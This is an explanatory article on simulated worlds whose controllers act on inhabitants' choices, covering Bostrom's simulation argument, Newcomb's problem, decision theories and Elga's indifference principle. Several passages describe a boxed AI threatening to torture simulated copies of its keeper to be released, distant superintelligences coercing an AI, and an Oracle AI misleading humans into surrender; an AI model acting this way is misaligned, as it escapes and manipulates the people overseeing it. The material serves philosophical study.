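# Simulated worlds whose outside controllers act on what the inhabitants choose

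## What is the scenario, and what ideas does it rest on?

In one family of thought experiments in philosophy and decision theory, the *inhabitants* of a world must make a choice, and they cannot tell whether their whole world is a computer simulation. If it is, a *host* runs the simulation and so produces everything they observe. An *outside actor*, beyond the simulation, will help, harm or ignore someone depending on what the inhabitants choose. The host and the outside actor may be the same party.

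Suppose a bank manager opens a letter. The sender claims to be running a thousand exact simulations of the manager's morning, each containing a manager who reads the same letter, and promises to hurt every simulated manager who refuses to open the vault. The manager reading it may be the unsimulated one (the *original*), whom the sender cannot hurt, or one of the thousand simulated ones (the *copies*), whom the sender can. Nothing in the office would let the manager tell which. The sender is making a *threat*, a conditional promise to do harm, made to change the target's choice. Philosophers know this kind of case mainly through *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (Elga 2004), where the recipient is a villain. In other versions, the outside actor makes no threat and instead offers a reward or just watches.

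The letter can influence the manager only if she takes seriously the idea that she might be in a simulation. Most people who take this idea seriously do so because of one argument.

### The simulation argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the simulation argument in 2003. In an earlier draft, Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, concludes that at least one of these propositions is true:

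1. Humanity will very probably go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, meaning a stage at which it has most of the technology that physical law allows.
2. Posthuman civilizations almost never run significant numbers of simulations of their own history ("ancestor-simulations").
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The argument assumes that a computer would have conscious experiences if it reproduced the processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, say neuron by neuron. Many specialists accept something close to this. In the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median respondent gave a 90% probability that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle. That claim is weaker than Bostrom's, because conscious computers could be possible even if copying a brain neuron by neuron were not enough to produce one.

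The scenario also assumes vast computing power. Bostrom estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take roughly 10³² to 10³⁵ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations per second. Even at the higher estimate, the simulation would take that computer a ten-millionth of a second. The host can reduce the computation by leaving out detail that nobody is observing, such as the inside of the Earth, and by generating microscopic detail only when someone looks through a microscope. If an inhabitant notices an error, the host can edit the inhabitant's memory, or rewind a few seconds and run the scene again. This is why the bank manager cannot settle her question by examining her surroundings more closely.

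The rest is arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of civilizations that reach the posthuman stage, *f* the share of those that want to run ancestor-simulations, and *n* the average number that each willing civilization runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, there are *pfn* simulated histories for every real one, and

fraction of people who are simulated = *pfn* / (*pfn* + 1).

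As a made-up example, if one civilization in a hundred reaches the posthuman stage, one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested one runs a million, then *pfn* is 100 and about 99% of all people with experiences like ours live in simulations. For that fraction to be only a tenth of a percent with the same *n*, the product of *p* and *f* must be about one in a billion. Since Bostrom thinks *n* would be enormous, either *p* is close to zero (the first proposition), or *f* is (the second), or the fraction of people living in simulations is close to one.

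The last step goes from the fraction to what a person should believe. A *credence* is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who trusts a forecast of a 70% chance of rain has a credence of 0.7 in rain, and may pack an umbrella without being convinced that it will rain. Bostrom holds that if simulated and unsimulated people cannot tell their experiences apart, your credence that you are simulated should equal the fraction of such people who are simulated. One objection is that we might live early, before anyone has built a simulation. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, agrees that we might, but replies that if simulated people greatly outnumber the rest and everyone guesses "early", almost everyone guesses wrong.

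None of this shows that we live in a simulation, although people often retell it as if it did. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, skips the first two propositions and goes straight from the large number of simulated beings to the conclusion that you are far more likely to be one of them. Greene (2020), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, keeps the argument conditional, writing that if we give our descendants a fair chance of running such simulations in large numbers, we should conclude that we are probably already in one. Someone who rejects that condition can accept the argument and still believe that the world is what it appears to be. Bostrom gives the third proposition a "substantial probability" but declines to name a figure. His 2001 draft recommends treating the three propositions as roughly equally likely, which would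 give the third a probability of about one third.

In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts that the counting is as straightforward as it seems. It starts from a base reality much like the universe we observe and covers only the simulations that such a universe could contain. Aaronson argues that it should also cover the possibility that our universe is simulated inside a larger one. In that case, the beings running the simulation need not be anybody's descendants. To say how likely that is, we would need starting odds on our place in a chain of simulations within simulations, and Aaronson has none to offer.

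Bostrom answers a related worry about the evidence by arguing that if we are in a simulation, the third proposition is true, and if we are not, our evidence about computing is what it seems to be and the reasoning holds. This supports the conclusion that at least one of the three propositions is true, but it does not supply the odds that Aaronson lacks, and an agent who has to act needs something like those odds. The three propositions also don't cover what a host might want, though Bostrom finds it conceivable that hosts would reward good behaviour.

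### Knowing, being unsure, and entertaining the idea

People can have quite different attitudes toward the idea that their world is simulated, and an outside actor can use only some of those attitudes.

A person could *know* that she lives in a simulation. In Bostrom's example, a window pops up in mid-air with a message saying that you live in a computer simulation and inviting you to click for more information. Someone who has seen the window is no longer an inhabitant in the sense used here, because she can now tell that she is in a simulation. An outside actor who runs copies of a person to find out what the original would do has good reason not to show them such a message, because a copy who has read it knows something the original does not and may behave differently.

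At the other end, a person can merely entertain the idea, as philosophy students do with the brain in a vat, an imagined brain that a scientist keeps alive and feeds with false experiences. Nobody can quite rule out being such a brain. Bostrom grants that if an infinite universe holds a few of them, a credence of exactly zero might be too low. But he sees no reason for serious doubt as long as brains in vats are rare enough compared with brains in skulls.

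*Being unsure* lies between these. The scenario requires this state, in which a person's credence is short of certainty but large enough to matter to a decision. How large that is depends on the stakes. Bostrom's own credence falls in this range, but he advises people to live much as they would in an unsimulated world, down to brushing their teeth. His reason, given in 2001, was that we understand too little about what posthumans would want. The letter to the bank manager is meant to fill that gap, since its sender has told her what he wants.

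If our civilization came close to technological maturity without meeting any great danger, the first proposition would look less likely and the other two more likely. Bostrom says that if we went on to run ancestor-simulations ourselves, we would have to conclude that we live in one.

The manager might know everything about the world as a whole, including how many simulations the sender is running, what happens in each, and how the original is getting on, and still wonder which of the managers *she* is. Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, calls beliefs about what time it is, where one is, or who one is *self-locating*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* opens with an everyday example from the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar round and round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized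 that he was that shopper. He had known all along that somebody was making a mess, but as Sider observes in *Perry on the Essential Indexical*, something in Perry's beliefs must have changed, because he stopped following the trail.

### Newcomb's problem and three ways of choosing

The letter leaves open how its sender will find out what the manager decides. If he watches each copy and then hurts the ones who refuse, a copy's refusal causes the harm to that copy, as with any other penalty. But an outside actor may forecast what somebody will do, or infer it from a copy, and act before that person has chosen. The choice and the actor's conduct are then correlated, although the choice does not cause the conduct. A standard puzzle about this in decision theory is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969.

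In *Newcomb's problem* you face two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that one, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the payoffs like this:

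| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) states conditions that many accounts of the scenario omit. The predictor fills the boxes before you start deliberating, and nobody can change the contents afterwards. She can't magically see the future. You have plenty of time to think and are free to change your mind. You care only about the money from this round, not about building a reputation for the next. You believe all of this, including the predictor's stated accuracy.

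*Causal decision theory* is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected effects. Your choice has no effect on what is already in the box. Let *q* be your credence that the million is there. Taking one box is then worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. This is true whatever *q* is, so a causal decision theorist takes both. People who take one box tend to end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that this unusual problem rewards irrational people, and that each of those people would have had another $1,000 if they had taken both boxes.

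*Evidential decision theory* is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news. Here your act is evidence about the prediction, so the credence that the box is full differs between the two acts. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calculates the value of one-boxing against a predictor who is right 99% of the time as 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. The value of two-boxing is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box. With these sums, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough to favor one-boxing. The usual objection is that the theory confuses signs with causes. In an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion both gives people a taste for it and kills them, the standard version of the theory implies that you shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion.

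The third theory is easier to explain using *precommitment*, which means settling in advance how one will act, so that others can rely on it. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) defines a commitment device as an arrangement that a person enters into to make it easier to carry out their own future plans. For example, a bank in the Philippines offered a savings account that locked customers' money away until they reached an amount or a date they had chosen. About one in three people offered the account opened one, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Count on Commitment*. Those savers wanted to keep themselves from abandoning a plan later, whereas the purpose of a binding promise in Newcomb's problem would be to influence the predictor's prediction.

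Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, note that a causal decision theorist would eagerly sign a contract forcing them to take one box if it were offered before the predictor made her forecast, because signing then would cause a better forecast. Without a contract, the same person takes both boxes once they are filled.

*Policy-based decision theory* is the view that you should choose the rule of conduct that does best across every situation in which it would be applied, and then follow it. In this theory the contract is unnecessary. One version, updateless decision theory, goes back to Dai's 2009 forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. McAllister (2011), *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the exact procedure. Before looking at any evidence, the agent lists every possible rule that assigns an act to each thing it might observe, works out the expected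 value of following each rule, and picks the best. It then looks at what it has observed and does what the chosen rule prescribes. In the functional version of Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, given that an accurate predictor has in effect worked through the same procedure. In both versions the agent takes one box. The forum essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests thinking of the approach as a general precommitment, made once, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

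Evidential and policy-based theorists agree about Newcomb's problem. They disagree about the smoking lesion, where the agent that Yudkowsky and Soares describe smokes because a lesion, unlike a prediction, does not depend on how anyone decides. They can also disagree when the agent learns something before it chooses. Dai uses a case in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks you for $100. On tails, she pays you $10,000, but only if she predicted that you would have paid the $100 on heads. Before the toss, and with a perfect predictor, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950. Once the coin comes up heads, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing. A policy-based agent still pays. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, causal and evidential agents both refuse, although both would have seen the value of agreeing to pay before the toss.

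Many philosophers think this is a mistake. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, considers a Newcomb problem in which both boxes are transparent, and holds that the rational choice is to take both, since that guarantees $1,000 more. He grants that nearly all the people who leave the $1,000 end up millionaires. The two camps disagree about whether the value of having a rule gives you a reason to follow it once you can see that following it will cost you money.

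Neal notes that fifty-seven years of debate about Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus. He connects the problem to simulated worlds by arguing that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate your thoughts, while a less accurate one could rely on statistics about people like you. If a simulation that accurate is conscious, then someone facing the two boxes cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulated one. In that version, the predictor both runs the simulation and acts from outside it on what the simulated person chooses.

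## What changes when the host and the threatening party are different?

A predictor in Newcomb's problem who simulates the person choosing both runs the simulation and fills the boxes according to the result. Different parties could do these two jobs. A laboratory that studies decision-making might run the simulation for its own purposes, and the predictor might just read the results and fill the boxes. The person choosing would notice no difference, but the party controlling her surroundings would no longer be the one responding to her choice. This affects what each party can do to her and why copies of her exist.

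### What each party needs

The host needs a powerful computer and enough information about the originals to copy them. It doesn't have to want anything from the inhabitants, or even know that an outside actor exists. Treutlein (2017) points out in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* that if the host wants a forecast, it must also keep the copies from learning that they are copies.

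The outside actor may own no computer. It needs a way to find out or guess what the inhabitants choose, and power over something they care about.

The inhabitants need a reason to believe that the outside actor exists, and some idea of what it wants. The bank manager gets both from a letter. The original and the copies must receive identically worded letters, because if only the copies received one, any manager with a letter would know that she was a copy. A sender who is also the host can put the letter into the simulation himself, while any other sender depends on someone else to do it.

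### One party in both roles

The best-known cases have only two parties. The blog post *The Hour I First Believed* retells one that it credits to Stuart Armstrong. A superintelligent AI is sealed in a box, where it can only compute and talk, and it wants its keeper to let it out. It tells him that it is running a million conscious copies of him and will torture them if he refuses. He replies that he doesn't care about copies of himself. The AI then says that it set all this up five minutes ago and that every copy is hearing the same message, and it suggests he work out the probability that he is the real one. Because the AI runs the copies itself, it can watch them choose and hurt them without leaving its box.

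Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes a version that works from much farther away. Suppose people on Earth build an AI whose goals refer to whoever is causing its observations, such as the programmers typing at its keyboard. A distant superintelligence simulates a great many AIs that the one on Earth cannot tell apart from itself. The AI on Earth may then conclude that it is probably one of the simulations, and that its "programmers" are whatever the superintelligence decided to put there. The superintelligence could gain control of everything the AI on Earth would later have controlled, and it would need only the computing power to run the simulations.

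In both cases, the host runs the simulation to apply pressure. It needs many copies because the target gives in only if it thinks it is probably one of them. The copies don't have to be accurate forecasts, as long as the target can't rule out being one. If the host could tell in advance that the target would never give in, it would have no reason to make any copies.

### A host with its own reasons

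Other hosts would run simulations to learn something. The forum post *Our Reality* imagines that our universe is a simulation run by a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI simulates species like ours to get a large enough sample of the superintelligences that such species build. According to the post, this hypothesis would explain several things, including our usual belief that we live in an unsimulated universe.

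That host would run its simulations whether or not anyone threatened the inhabitants, so resolving never to give in to threats would not make them any less likely to be in a simulation. If a host made copies only to frighten people, the same resolution might mean that it made no copies at all. This is probably the biggest effect of separating the roles.

The outside actor can't watch events in the simulation as the host can. It has to get the forecast from the host, which might publish it, sell it or fail to guard it. The actor may see only a one-line report that the community paid, and it has to trust that report, since a host that disliked threats could withhold or falsify the forecast.

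A threatening party that isn't the host can't harm the simulated copies, reward them or send them a message without the host's help. If a stranger threatens to hurt simulated bank managers, for example, he is bluffing unless whoever runs the simulation gives him access to it. Such a party can still do a great deal to people outside the simulation.

### Three ways for the choice to matter

An outside actor can intervene *inside the simulation* to punish or reward the copies for what they choose, as the sender of the bank manager's letter promises to do.

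The forum post *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* tells a more elaborate story of this kind. (The Solomonoff prior is a mathematical rule that gives simpler explanations more weight, and the story doesn't depend on it.) In the story, humanity has built an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that honestly predicts what people will observe if they make a given decision. An alien civilization demands territory. The humans ask the Oracle how likely their president is to approve, ten years later, of how they handled the crisis if they fight, and how likely if they give in.

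By any normal calculation, the humans would win the war and the president would be pleased. But the Oracle reasons that it is probably in a simulation that takes little compute, contains only the Oracle and its observations, and is being run to influence Oracles in real universes. It estimates that the simulators' values are more likely to resemble the aliens' than humanity's. Such simulators would show it a satisfied president if it favored giving in and a dissatisfied one if it favored war. So it predicts that giving in will satisfy the president, and the humans hand over their planets.

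This comes close to a three-party case, because the aliens make the threat and somebody else runs the simulation. But the aliens' conduct doesn't depend on what happens in any simulation, and they may not know of any. The simulators control the rewards, so they are both host and outside actor, and the aliens benefit only by luck.

The story also shows how a host's motive limits what its simulation contains. A farmer in the surrendered territory asks why anybody would simulate his miserable life in such detail if they only wanted to influence the Oracle. The Oracle agrees this would be a good point if he existed, but it thinks he consists only of the one sentence it has just heard. A host that wanted to forecast a whole community couldn't save computation this way, because it would need to simulate the farmers too.

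An outside actor can also *read the result of the simulation and act outside it*. The actor needs only the output, but has to wait for the simulation to finish. Neal considers Newcomb's problem with a predictor that works this way. If you are the real participant, your decision gets you the contents of the boxes you take, and if you are the simulated one, it determines whether the predictor puts the million in the real participant's box. The copy's choice causally affects what happens to the original, so even a causal decision theorist who might be the copy has to take that effect into account.

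The consequence can be something other than money. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies a tester who may run an agent in simulation several times and deploys it only if it behaved as intended. *The Hour I First Believed* speculates that distant superintelligences simulate people like us to decide whom to bargain with. On that view, being kind to a beggar might persuade millions of these superintelligences to be friendlier to the kind person's values.

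Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, work out the full mathematics of a case with a neutral host. Two AI agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Before they move, the host, a device with no goals of its own, simulates them playing and shows them the result. Each agent is the other's outside actor, because it can see what the other's copy did and respond in the real game.

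This achieves nothing with a single simulation. The simulated agents have no simulation to watch, so any agent that has watched one knows that it is real and that its choice can no longer affect what the other agent does, and both defect. Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated agents watch simulations too, as do the agents in those simulations, and so on. Each time the device tries to start another level, there is a small chance, say 1%, that it fails, so the chain doesn't go on forever. At 1%, there are on average 99 simulated pairs of agents for each real pair.

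An agent in this setup can cooperate if its opponent cooperated in every simulation it has watched, and defect otherwise. If both agents follow this rule, neither gains by departing from it. An agent benefits from defecting only in the real game, but it is very probably in a simulation, where defecting only shows the agents watching that it can't be trusted. An agent could also use this kind of rule for extortion, by threatening to defect unless the other lets itself be exploited whenever the number of simulations it has watched is divisible by ten.

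Finally, an outside actor can *predict the choice without simulating anyone*. It might use statistics about similar people, or read a program's source code and work out what the program will do. If there are no copies, the inhabitants must be the originals, and they face the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem.

It can be hard to tell from the inside whether anyone has run a simulation. Arbital notes that the distant superintelligence would prefer to make the AI on Earth *expect* simulations without running them, and that the damage actually comes from the AI's own model of the superintelligence. A commenter on the page replies that an AI able to recognize the bluff would give the superintelligence a reason to run the simulations after all, because they would take very few resources.

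### Where the harm can fall

The boxed AI threatens copies of its keeper. Even an entirely selfish keeper has a reason to worry if he thinks he might be one of them. If he could prove that he was the original, the threat would sway him only if he cared about the copies for their own sake.

When the harm falls on *the originals*, this is reversed. A selfish copy who knew she was a copy would have nothing to fear from an outside actor that can't reach into the simulation. A threat against the originals influences her only if she thinks she might be one of them, or if she cares what happens to them. Kovarik and colleagues settle the matter by assuming that their simulated agents care only about their effect on the real world. They say they aren't taking a view on whether events in virtual worlds matter, and note that the philosopher David Chalmers argues we should care about such events.

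The Oracle post gives a reason to weigh the real world more heavily, at least for a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total good. A bad decision about the aliens could lose humanity a large part of the real universe. In a limited simulation, the same mistake affects only the small region the simulators created. The post attributes much of the disaster to the humans asking which outcome was more likely instead of how much depended on each possibility. This argument implies that the simulated losses are smaller, but not that they are zero, since the copies can suffer if they are conscious.

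The harm can also fall on something else the inhabitants value. The Oracle loses nothing when the aliens take over, but the farmer's family goes into bondage. An outside actor might threaten the host's world. The copies would then have a selfish reason to care about that world, since the computer running them is there.

### The tribute example

The three-party version seems to have no standard published statement. The following example draws on published cases, most of which involve two parties. It combines a threat to someone who may be a copy, from Elga's case, with a host who has no stake in the outcome, from Kovarik and colleagues.

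A host wants to forecast how a community would respond to a demand for tribute, so it simulates that community once. The simulated community receives a demand in the same words that a real one would use. The copies pay or refuse, and the host records which. An outside actor with a fleet of raiding ships sees the forecast. It has no access to the simulation, so it can only make the same demand of the original community or leave that community alone.

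If the originals receive a demand and pay, they lose 10 shiploads of grain. If they refuse, the raiders carry out the threat and the originals lose 100. If no demand comes, they lose nothing. Any grain the copies hand over is simulated and doesn't count as a loss. The copies care about the originals, so both groups want the originals to lose as little as possible. Nobody shows the originals the forecast, because anyone who had seen it would know she was not a copy.

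The outside actor may be one of two types. A *fixed threatener* makes its demand regardless of how it expects the inhabitants to respond. Perhaps its captains have standing orders to visit every town on the coast, and no one reads the forecast before the fleet sails. A *selective threatener* makes its demand only of those it expects to give in. In this example, it sails only if the copies paid, perhaps because burning a town that refuses uses up resources and brings in no grain.

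The inhabitants know all of this, including which type of threatener they face. They don't know whether they are the originals or the copies. The original community's losses are:

| What the copies do | What the originals would do if they received a demand | Loss with a fixed threatener | Loss with a selective threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | 10 | 10 |
| Pay | Refuse | 100 | 100 |
| Refuse | Pay | 10 | 0 |
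| Refuse | Refuse | 100 | 0 |

If the copies are faithful, the originals would do whatever the copies did, so only the top and bottom rows can occur. In the middle rows, the forecast was wrong. The table includes them because a causal decision theorist asks what would happen if one group chose differently while the other group's choice stayed the same.

With a fixed threatener, both communities read the demand whatever anyone does, and the copies' choice doesn't affect the loss. With a selective threatener, the originals read the demand only if the copies gave in. So an inhabitant who reads a selective threatener's demand is either a copy, whose answer will decide whether the fleet sails, or an original whose copy has already given in.

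## Should an agent who may have been copied think it is the copy?

An inhabitant who reads the raiders' demand needs some idea of how likely she is to be a copy before she can weigh her options. Much of the philosophical debate about that likelihood goes back to the villain in Elga's 2004 paper.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never sends false or misleading messages. The Force writes that it has just created a duplicate of Dr. Evil, called Dup, and put him in a replica battlestation that the Force controls. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's at every moment, so both of them are reading this message. If, within ten minutes, Dup does what would amount to deactivating the battlestation and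 surrendering, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

The Force is both host and outside actor, and it can harm only the copy. Dup is a physical duplicate in a real room, but the reasoning would be the same if he were a simulation.

Elga argues that after reading the message, Dr. Evil should be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr. Evil, and that he should surrender. Dr. Evil and Dup are in exactly the same state of mind, so he can't be sure which of them he is. If he is Dup and refuses to surrender, he will be tortured, and his plans aren't worth that risk. Elga rejects the reasoning Dr. Evil might have used before any message came. He might have told himself that he was certainly Dr. Evil, that his station was impregnable, and that any duplicate who felt just as certain would be wrong, but that he didn't care what happened to duplicates.

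Elga argues that Dr. Evil can't rule out being Dup by remembering his youth as an evil mastermind, because Dup would have the same memories without having lived through that youth. He compares Dr. Evil to O'Leary, who spends a night locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first awakening. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier awakening, but he shouldn't conclude that it is 1:00, because he would remember none at 2:00 either. Similarly, Dr. Evil can still trust his memories about what happened to Dr. Evil, but he can't use them to determine whether it happened to him.

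### The indifference principle

To state the general rule, Elga uses the notion of a *centered world*. This is a complete way the world might be, with one individual and one time marked as "me, now". Two centered worlds are *similar* if they meet both of these conditions:

- They belong to the same possible world, so they differ at most in who or when the marked individual is.
- The marked individuals are in subjectively indistinguishable states, with the same apparent memories and experiences that feel just the same.

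The principle is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence." Someone who knows that *n* exact copies of her exist should therefore have credence *n*/(*n* + 1) that she is one of them. For the bank manager who fully believes the letter about a thousand copies, that credence is 1000/1001.

Dropping the first condition would have absurd results. A possible world could contain only a deluded brain in a vat, with experiences just like yours. If all indistinguishable predicaments deserved equal credence, you would have to think you were as likely to be that brain as an ordinary person in the ordinary world. Elga explicitly rejects this broader claim. His principle doesn't apply because the brain and the ordinary person belong to different possible worlds, and you may think one far less likely than the other.

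Dr. Evil knows that there is a station on the moon and a replica of it in a lab. He can keep all his beliefs about the world and be unsure only which of the two he is in. Elga compares him to a maintenance man imagined by the philosopher Hartry Field. The man is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that they are all running a program labeled MAINTENANCE MAN DUSTS BRAINS IN VATS. If there are a great many of these brains and their experiences match his, he should be confident that he is one of them.

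### When it is unclear whether there are copies

The principle applies only within a world, so it doesn't determine how likely it is that any copies exist. Suppose the bank manager thinks there is a 1% chance that the letter is true. If she keeps that figure and divides it equally among the 1,001 managers, her credence that she is a copy is just under 1%.

Carlsmith (2022) defends the *self-indication assumption* in *A Stranger Priority?*. This assumption favors worlds that contain more people with exactly your experiences. On the standard version, a world with 1,001 such managers gets 1,001 times the weight it would otherwise have, which raises the manager's credence that she is a copy from about 1% to about 91%.

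The same disagreement comes up in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put someone to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first awakening. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) points out that indifference gives the two tails awakenings equal credence, but doesn't by itself justify giving all three possible awakenings a credence of one third. Elga uses a further argument to reach one third.

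The tribute example has this structure when the threatener is selective, because only the copies read the demand if they refuse, but both the copies and the originals read it if they pay. Suppose an inhabitant initially thinks the copies are equally likely to pay or refuse. When she reads the demand, she could be a copy that refuses, a copy that pays, or an original. If she gives these three possibilities equal credence, as in the one-third answer to Sleeping Beauty, her credence that she is an original is 1/3. If she still thinks the copies are equally likely to pay or refuse, and divides her credence that they pay equally between being a copy and being an original, it is 1/4. With a fixed threatener, both groups read the demand whether the copies pay or refuse, so her credence is 1/2.

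### From a coin toss to equal credence

Elga tries to prove his principle, starting from a simple case called *Duplication*. While Al sleeps, researchers build a duplicate of him and put it in a room that matches his own. Both wake up the next day, in states that neither could tell apart. Al knows the plan in advance.

The next case adds a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it after Al falls asleep and duplicate him whichever way it lands. The coin makes no difference to the duplication, so whatever Al should think about who he is in this case, he should also think in the simpler one. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes:

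1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. If he learned that he was Al, his credence in heads should still be 10%.
3. If he learned that *either* he was Al and the coin landed heads, *or* he was the duplicate and it landed tails, his credence in heads should still be 10%.

Equal credence follows by arithmetic. By claim 2, "tails and I'm Al" must be nine times as likely as "heads and I'm Al". By claim 3, so must "tails and I'm the duplicate". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and since they add up to 90%, each gets 45%. "Heads and I'm Al" gets a ninth of that, or 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and I'm the duplicate".

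| | I'm Al | I'm the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% |
| Total | 50% | 50% |

Claim 1 is hard to dispute, because Al knew the chance of heads beforehand. Claim 2 seems safe, because the coin has nothing to do with who he is. Elga recognizes that claim 3 is controversial and defends it with a case called *Coma*. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but they wake only one of the two and put the other in a coma. They wake Al if the coin landed heads and the duplicate if it landed tails. Whoever wakes up knows exactly what claim 3 describes.

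Elga argues that this person's credence in heads should be 10%. Before going to sleep, Al knew that the chance of heads was 10% and that somebody would wake up in just this state however the coin landed. Waking up in that state is therefore no evidence about the coin.

If Al trusted his memories instead, he would wake up believing he was the original and conclude that the coin had landed heads. The duplicate would reason the same way, so whoever woke up would be confident of heads, although the coin lands tails nine times out of ten. Al could have predicted this the night before, and Elga thinks he should see that it is a mistake.

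An appendix extends the argument to any two similar centered worlds, using the question of what a person should believe if she learned that she was in one of the two.

### Is the proof circular?

Al has in fact learned something relevant when he wakes up in *Coma*. He now knows that he is Al if the coin landed heads and the duplicate if it landed tails. Whether this should change his credence in heads depends on how likely he already thought it was that he was Al. Let *a* be the credence he would have in being Al if both of them had woken up. By the ordinary rules of probability, his credence in heads in *Coma* should be

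0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)).

This comes to Elga's 10% only if *a* is exactly 1/2, which is what the proof is supposed to establish. If *a* is 0.9, it comes to 50%. Someone who would wake up 90% sure of being Al can reject claim 3 without contradicting herself.

The proof isn't circular for someone who finds claim 3 plausible before accepting equal credence. People can reasonably disagree about whether it is. They can also reject the proof and still think equal credence is a sensible default when nothing favors either possibility. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) likewise says that the principle must rest on plausibility assumptions, because the laws of probability alone don't imply it. A Dr. Evil who stayed 99% sure he was the original might be unreasonable, but he wouldn't be making a mathematical error.

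### Uncertainty, infinity and evidence

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, doubts that equal credence is even a sensible default, arguing that the principle confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because she doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each slot a particular probability. Someone wondering about the price of copper in twenty years faces uncertainty, because no particular probability is justified. Weatherson thinks Dr. Evil's question about who he is resembles the one about copper, since his ignorance isn't evidence for 50% or any other probability.

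On this view, a rational person can have a range of credences, such as 0.4 to 0.6, 0.2 to 0.8, or even 0 to 1. She can still treat the two possibilities alike by giving both the same range.

This also gives Weatherson a reply to *Coma*. Suppose Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back, and Jane, who knows nothing about horses, hears him celebrating a win. She now knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Before she heard him, she had good reason to put the chance of a 2 at one in six, but now it must match the chance that horse 2 won, and she has no good number for that. Al is in a similar position when he wakes up, because he knows that his coin landed heads if and only if he is the original. He has no reason to raise or lower his credence in heads, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to keep it at 10%.

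How much this matters to Dr. Evil depends on the stakes. If torture would be ten times as bad for him as giving up his plan, he should surrender whenever his credence that he is Dup is above 1/11, or about 0.09. A range of 0.2 to 0.8 lies entirely above that, so he should still surrender. If torture and losing the plan would be equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, which falls inside the range, so it is unclear whether he should surrender.

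Weatherson also argues that indifference leads to paradoxes. In one story, Dr. Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of a woman named Morgan and numbers them on the left leg in invisible ink. He makes them all immortal, wipes their memories every fifty years, and records the number of wipes on the right leg. Morgan wonders whether her left-leg number is at least as large as her right-leg number. Suppose the left-leg number is 57. Only 58 possible right-leg numbers are small enough, and infinitely many are too large, so if all are equally likely, the probability that the left-leg number is at least as large is 0. The same is true of any left-leg number. But if she starts with the right-leg number, the same reasoning gives a probability of 1.

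Morgan can avoid the contradiction by giving up the natural rule that if something has the same probability whatever the number on your leg turns out to be, then that is its probability. Weatherson finds this rule more plausible than indifference, but he admits that his argument isn't conclusive, because some theorists reject the rule for other reasons.

A second story requires only the possibility of infinitely many copies. Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on 6. Otherwise he releases him, makes two duplicates, tells them the same story, and rolls again. He keeps doubling the size of the batch until a 6 comes up, and then tortures the latest batch. (If a 6 never comes up, he tortures everybody.) Each Odysseus can reason that his chance of torture is one in six, because that is the chance of a 6. But if he counts all the Odysseuses there will ever be, more than half of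 them get tortured, whether that is 1 of 1, 2 of 3, 4 of 7, or a later number in the series.

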